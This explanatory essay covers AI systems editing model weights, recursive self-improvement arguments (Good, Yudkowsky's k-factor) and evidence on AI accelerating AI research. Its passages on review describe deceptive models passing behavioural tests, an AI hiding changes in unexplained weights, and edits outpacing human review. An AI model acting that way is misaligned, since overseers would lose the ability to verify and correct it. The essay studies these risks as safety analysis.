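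Astra traced the loops to one direction in the residual stream and changed the output weights of 64 neurons in each of two layers. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, recovered the formula from the published model:

new W = W − 6 × u × (uᵀW)

W contains the neurons' output weights, and u is the direction, with length 1. The edit multiplies the part of each neuron's output along u by 1 − 6, or −5, and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron that added 0.2 in that direction now subtracts 1.0.

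The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. The score on an instruction-following test rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Astra had only one attempt with each budget, and that 25 runs of the model instead of 50 gave 14.1%.

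The edit removed an obstacle and probably added little mathematical ability. The unedited model already scores 41.0% on the same problems when it skips its long reasoning stage. Astra also couldn't improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops.

Syed looked for side effects by testing the edited model without the reasoning stage. Its MATH-500 score fell from 41.0% to 37.2%, which could be due to chance, while its scores on school mathematics and programming rose slightly. These tests cover only a small part of what the model can do.

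Ordinary training can fix the loops with a much smaller edit. Syed used gradients to choose 140 weights and trained only those. This raised accuracy to 39.0% with a limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with about 19% for Astra's edit under the same conditions. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, Syed's best single edit scored 46.7%, and a combination of the two methods reached 62.2%. When Syed trained about as many weights as Astra had changed, even randomly chosen ones worked. Choosing the right weights therefore matters less for an edit of that size than one might assume from the 0.016% figure.

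Other AI editors fixed the same fault in different places. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 edit the model, which raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%. Claude changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning, and rescaled the output, which made the choice of tokens more random. The rescaling alone brought the score to about 21%. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Syed, 2026) reports that changing 1,023 values in the output weights of a single neuron added 29 points.

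Success on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that the editor found the cause of a fault. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor may find a good edit by searching instead of understanding the network. An editor can also succeed without repairing the network. In Kundu's experiments with game controllers, Claude's edits got a car up a hill and landed a spacecraft, which the trained networks had always failed to do. But nine of the ten edits switched off the trained units and replaced them with a textbook controller.

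### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights. It could run code and test its edits on practice problems, without using gradients. In five of eight sessions, it withdrew its edit. The best of the other three edits added 0.5 to one kind of bias term throughout the model. This raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, mainly because the model finished more answers before reaching the token limit. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another.

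Smaller versions of the model did badly. The 9-billion-weight version added random noise to its weights and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

In another test, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27B model with noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found a weight in the damaged matrix 1,397 times larger than typical. It capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, which raised accuracy to 33.0%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, close to the original 58.5%, so the changes to the other matrices undid much of the repair.

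Unwanted effects also appear when AI editors add new behaviour. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had frontier models edit the weights of weaker models to add small tasks. The edits usually left perplexity unchanged, but they worked less well when the prompt was reworded. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, concludes that current models aren't precise enough to patch large language models without risking serious damage to other abilities.

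Goedecke argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that Astra did what a competent human researcher would have done. Astra compared texts that loop with texts that don't, measured which weights contributed to the difference, and tested changes to them. This did not require a legible design. Qwen's models are ordinary networks, and the fault was easy to see in their output.

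## Would a legible network be easier for an AI to rewrite?

AI systems have already repaired ordinary networks, so an AI doesn't need a legible design to make a useful edit. Legibility would matter more if it made such edits reliable, or allowed improvements large enough to lead to further ones. The idea that an AI's improvements could build on one another is about 60 years old, and its early supporters disagreed about whether the AI would have to understand itself.

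### Designing a successor and editing oneself

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first well-known version of this argument. In a passage that Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

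This argument requires the machine to be good at designing machines, whatever they are made of, but not to be able to read its own workings. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought a theory of the brain would only partly explain its behaviour.

Self-understanding became part of the argument with seed AI. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described four levels of understanding that such a system might reach:

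1. It can rewrite code without changing the algorithm, as a compiler does to make a program faster.
2. It knows what a piece of code is for, so it can replace one algorithm with another that does the same job.
3. It can tell how much an algorithm contributes to its thinking, so it can invent and test new ones, though they may be no better.
4. It understands how its parts combine to produce intelligence, and can add a new process that contributes to it.

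An AI made of opaque weights would have trouble getting past the first level by reading itself. It could speed up the code that multiplies its matrices, but the matrices contain no explanation of what their numbers are for. A legible network would provide some of that explanation. For example, an AI that read the string circuit in Gao and colleagues' model could learn that one channel marks where a string opened and another records the type of quote.

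Yudkowsky expected a weak AI to understand only small parts of itself, and to start with parts for which programmers had supplied a clear measure of success. This describes the editing experiments of 2026 fairly well, in which AI systems changed a few weights to raise a benchmark score.

Whether small improvements add up to an explosion depends on how many further improvements each one makes possible. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper compares this to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If each improvement leads to k more of the same size, then for k below 1

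total improvements = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and unlimited if k is 1 or more. If legibility raised k by 0.1, the total would rise only from 2 to 2.5 if k started at 0.5, but would grow without limit if k started at 0.9. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only as an illustration and doubts that anyone can yet do such precise calculations for AI. The effect of legibility could therefore be minor or decisive, depending on the value of k, which nobody knows.

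### Four steps in rewriting a part

To rewrite part of a network, an AI has to find the part responsible for a behaviour, predict what a change to it would do, devise something better, and check for side effects.

Legible designs have helped most with finding the part of the network to change. Weight-sparse models need far fewer connections for a task than dense models with the same loss, and 11 neurons in the Sparse Transformer account for most of a prediction about a hungry character. But these are simple behaviours in small models, and pruning sometimes finds a circuit that the full model doesn't use. AI editors have also located faults in models that weren't built to be legible. Takehi and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Kundu had AI systems edit only ordinary language models, so their results can't show whether legibility would have made the job easier. A direct test would be to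 plant the same fault in a sparse and a dense model with equal loss, then compare how often an AI editor repaired each one and how many attempts it needed.

The best evidence that legibility helps predict effects is the bracket-counting circuit, which researchers used to find two kinds of prompt on which the model failed as expected. But they had changed the prompts, and the effect of changing the weights can be harder to predict. For example, the Sparse Transformer has backup routes, so an editor who knew only its three-neuron circuit for "mirror" would wrongly expect the word to disappear without those neurons. Steerling-8B makes it easy to calculate a concept's effect on each token's score, but suppressing a concept still had effects that the developers didn't expect.

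Devising a better part takes knowledge that may not be in the network at all. The bracket circuit fails on long lists because it measures the share of tokens that are opening brackets, which falls as the list grows. One possible repair uses a second attention head to average a marker that is 1 on the first token and 0 on all the others. With n tokens so far, that average is 1/n, and the model can compute

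share − 1.5 × (1/n) = (number of opening brackets − 1.5) / n

The result is positive when the text has at least two opening brackets, however long it is. For a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens, the result is 0.05 − 0.0375 = 0.0125, so the model would correctly close both lists. For a simple list with one bracket in 40 tokens, it is −0.0125. The next head would have to respond to these small differences, which shrink as the text gets longer.

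The repaired circuit still fails when a comment contains a stray bracket, because it counts that bracket too. To fix that, it would need a way to recognise comments. Reading the old circuit shows why it fails, but repairing it also requires knowing how to turn averages into a count.

Sparse weights make it easier for an editor to check for side effects. The four parts in the explanation of the string circuit have 41 connections in total, few enough for an AI to examine one by one. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, four such parts would have 16,384 connections, because each neuron or attention channel connects to every residual channel on both sides. A dense model with the same loss could be narrower, which would reduce the difference.

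However, an edit can affect parts of the network that aren't directly connected to the edited part, through the layers in between. For example, changing the string circuit's double-quote detector might affect docstrings, and most of the nonzero weights that researchers sampled in that model have no reliable rule an editor could use to predict such effects. The editor would still have to test the edited model on a wide range of text, as it would with a dense one.

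### Fixing faults and raising general ability

Rewriting a bracket counter would make the model better at closing lists, but hardly more capable overall. If the repair lowers the loss by 1 on one token in 10,000, the average loss falls by 0.0001. For a model with an average loss of 2, a new training method that lowers the loss by 1% would reduce it as much as 200 such repairs.

The largest gains from direct edits so far came from fixing faults, such as the loops that Astra stopped in a small model, and a model has a limited number of such faults. Qwen3.5-27B's best edit to its own weights was similar, and its sessions didn't build on one another.

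In Yudkowsky's terms, these systems understand a few components, while people and training still do nearly all the work of improving AI. To raise a network's general ability by rewriting it, an AI would have to make thousands of independent repairs or improve something the whole network depends on, such as how it combines steps of reasoning. Researchers haven't found a short description of any such mechanism, even in a sparse model.

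### Would training do the job anyway?

An AI can improve a network by training it, without knowing what any weight does. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) treats learning as a route to self-improvement separate from changes to hardware, code or goals, and argues that small gains from several routes could add up to a mild form of superintelligence. Training is also the better tool when there are plenty of examples. Astra's hand-written digit recognisers, for instance, did far worse than a trained network of the same design.

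Rewriting should have an advantage over training when a better design requires several changes that only help together. Yudkowsky makes this point about evolution, which rarely finds two mutations that are harmful separately but useful together, whereas a programmer can plan both. Training can get stuck in a similar way because, although it changes many weights at once, it does so in small steps that each tend to lower the error. Sometimes a program can make the larger jumps needed to escape without reading the network. In brain-inspired modular training, for example, it finds useful neuron swaps by trial and error.

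A harder problem for legible designs is that they need more compute. Under the conversion described earlier, needing 100 times as much compute corresponds to a loss about 32% higher, or 2.64 for a legible model where a dense one has 2.00. To catch up, the legible model would need more than 6,000 repairs the size of the bracket repair, even if nobody improved the dense model in the meantime.

The performance penalty also makes a legible AI worse at editing itself. If an AI's ability to understand complicated systems grows with its general ability, as Yudkowsky assumes, a legible AI that is years behind the best dense model would understand its own weights less well than that model could. A developer could have the dense model do the editing. But unless the edits closed the gap, the edited network would still be less capable than the dense model and a poor choice to make the next round of edits,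 so the chain of improvements would stop there.

The penalty could fall with better chips and software for sparse networks. Alternatively, an AI could make a legible copy of one part of a dense model, edit the copy and transfer the change back. The bridges that Gao and colleagues built do some of this, but they translate activations, so the edit has to be repeated every time the dense model runs. To make it permanent, the AI would have to train the dense model to imitate its edited behaviour.

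The sparse decomposition that Yan and colleagues developed offers a more direct route, because its units are pieces of the weight matrix itself. If an AI replaced one unit, it could update the original matrix like this:

new W = W − old unit + new unit

The rest of W would stay unchanged, including whatever the decomposition missed. This would avoid the extra compute needed to run a sparse model. But the units are complex, so the AI would often replace something it didn't fully understand.

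An AI may not find a better algorithm even if the part it is studying is perfectly readable. At Yudkowsky's third level, an AI can invent and test algorithms but may still do worse than its programmers. If the AI already knows a better algorithm, it may have no reason to study the old one. In Kundu's game controllers, for example, Claude usually bypassed the trained units and put in a textbook controller.

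A replacement part still has to connect to the rest of the network, and legibility could help more with that than with explaining the old part. A game controller has known inputs and outputs, such as a car's speed and the direction to push it. But a new bracket counter inside a language model has to read the channels that signal an opening bracket and write to the one that stores the nesting depth. In an ordinary network, those signals may be spread over many channels that also carry other information.

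### How AI is speeding up AI research now

The most detailed public evidence about AI improving AI is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

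METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The estimated speed-up drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

AI mostly contributes to AI development by doing researchers' work. besthub.dev's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?* summarises an Anthropic paper that describes Claude writing code, running experiments, fixing bugs and suggesting what to try next. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main repository. The new code and experiments help Anthropic train better models, but the weights of those models are as opaque as before.

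Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Their discoveries act as "compute multipliers", which make a given amount of training compute go further:

capability = compute multipliers × training compute

Since training compute isn't growing faster than before, the multipliers have to grow about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so the researchers need to do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up.

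Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit, because Anthropic had good reason to increase its compute for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Tadepalli uses a similar formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute for experiments makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli therefore estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate input.

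The acceleration may have a different cause. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that jump. Anthropic's similar-looking speed-up in late 2025 could be a delayed effect of the same kind of training.

These accounts disagree about how much AI contributes, but all of them describe progress through better training methods, software or more experiments. Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's findings doesn't mention any gains from an AI editing weights directly. Researchers have reported gains from such edits in separate experiments, mostly on small models or single faults. The public record can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that what it saw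 included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

AI development at Anthropic therefore looks more like Good's argument than Yudkowsky's. AI is helping to build better successors without first having to understand its own weights. If this continues, an intelligence explosion could happen without legible networks, so keeping networks opaque wouldn't prevent one.

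### Who benefits from a readable change?

Legibility that helps an AI choose an edit can also help people check it. If an AI retrains a dense network, nearly every weight changes, and people can judge the result only by testing how the new model behaves. If it rewrites one part of a legible network, they can compare the old part with the new one and see what else that part is connected to.

Barez and colleagues say behavioural tests may not be enough, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it is tested. Training on human feedback or deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour might not reveal the problem either. They hope that studying a model's internal mechanisms will help people detect and control deception, but say it isn't clear that current methods are good enough. They also warn that a partial or wrong explanation could create false confidence, and that attackers could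 use knowledge of a model's internals.

False confidence is especially dangerous when an AI has made the edits. A reviewer might approve a new circuit that looks sensible but works differently in the full model, as some of Drori's circuits did. An AI could also hide something in weights that nobody has explained, which are still most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models tested so far.

An AI could also edit a legible network faster than people could review the changes. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they explained. At that pace, reviewing 100 edits a day would take 100 people. A developer could use other AI systems as reviewers, but then people would have to trust those systems. Barbiero and colleagues' definition of interpretability allows the reader to be an AI, but a network that only an AI could read would be easier for an AI to rewrite while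 giving people little of the benefit of legibility.

Interpretability research could speed up AI development even if no AI ever edits its own weights. Draye and colleagues found that a language model can work almost as well with fewer than 1% of its attention connections, which suggests that developers may be able to skip some computation. A researcher who discovers why a model fails on long lists can also use that to design better training data.

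The same conflict affected METR's assessment. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Details of how a leading company improves its models would help the public judge the risk but would also help competitors.

AI developers already have a fast way to improve models without reading their weights, so legible networks would probably add little to their progress for now. People who want to know what changed inside a new model have much weaker alternatives, so they have more to gain. That favours legibility, provided that people can read the networks and the explanations are faithful. The case for legibility would weaken if an AI learned to find general improvements by reading a network, especially if it could do so much faster than people could review them.
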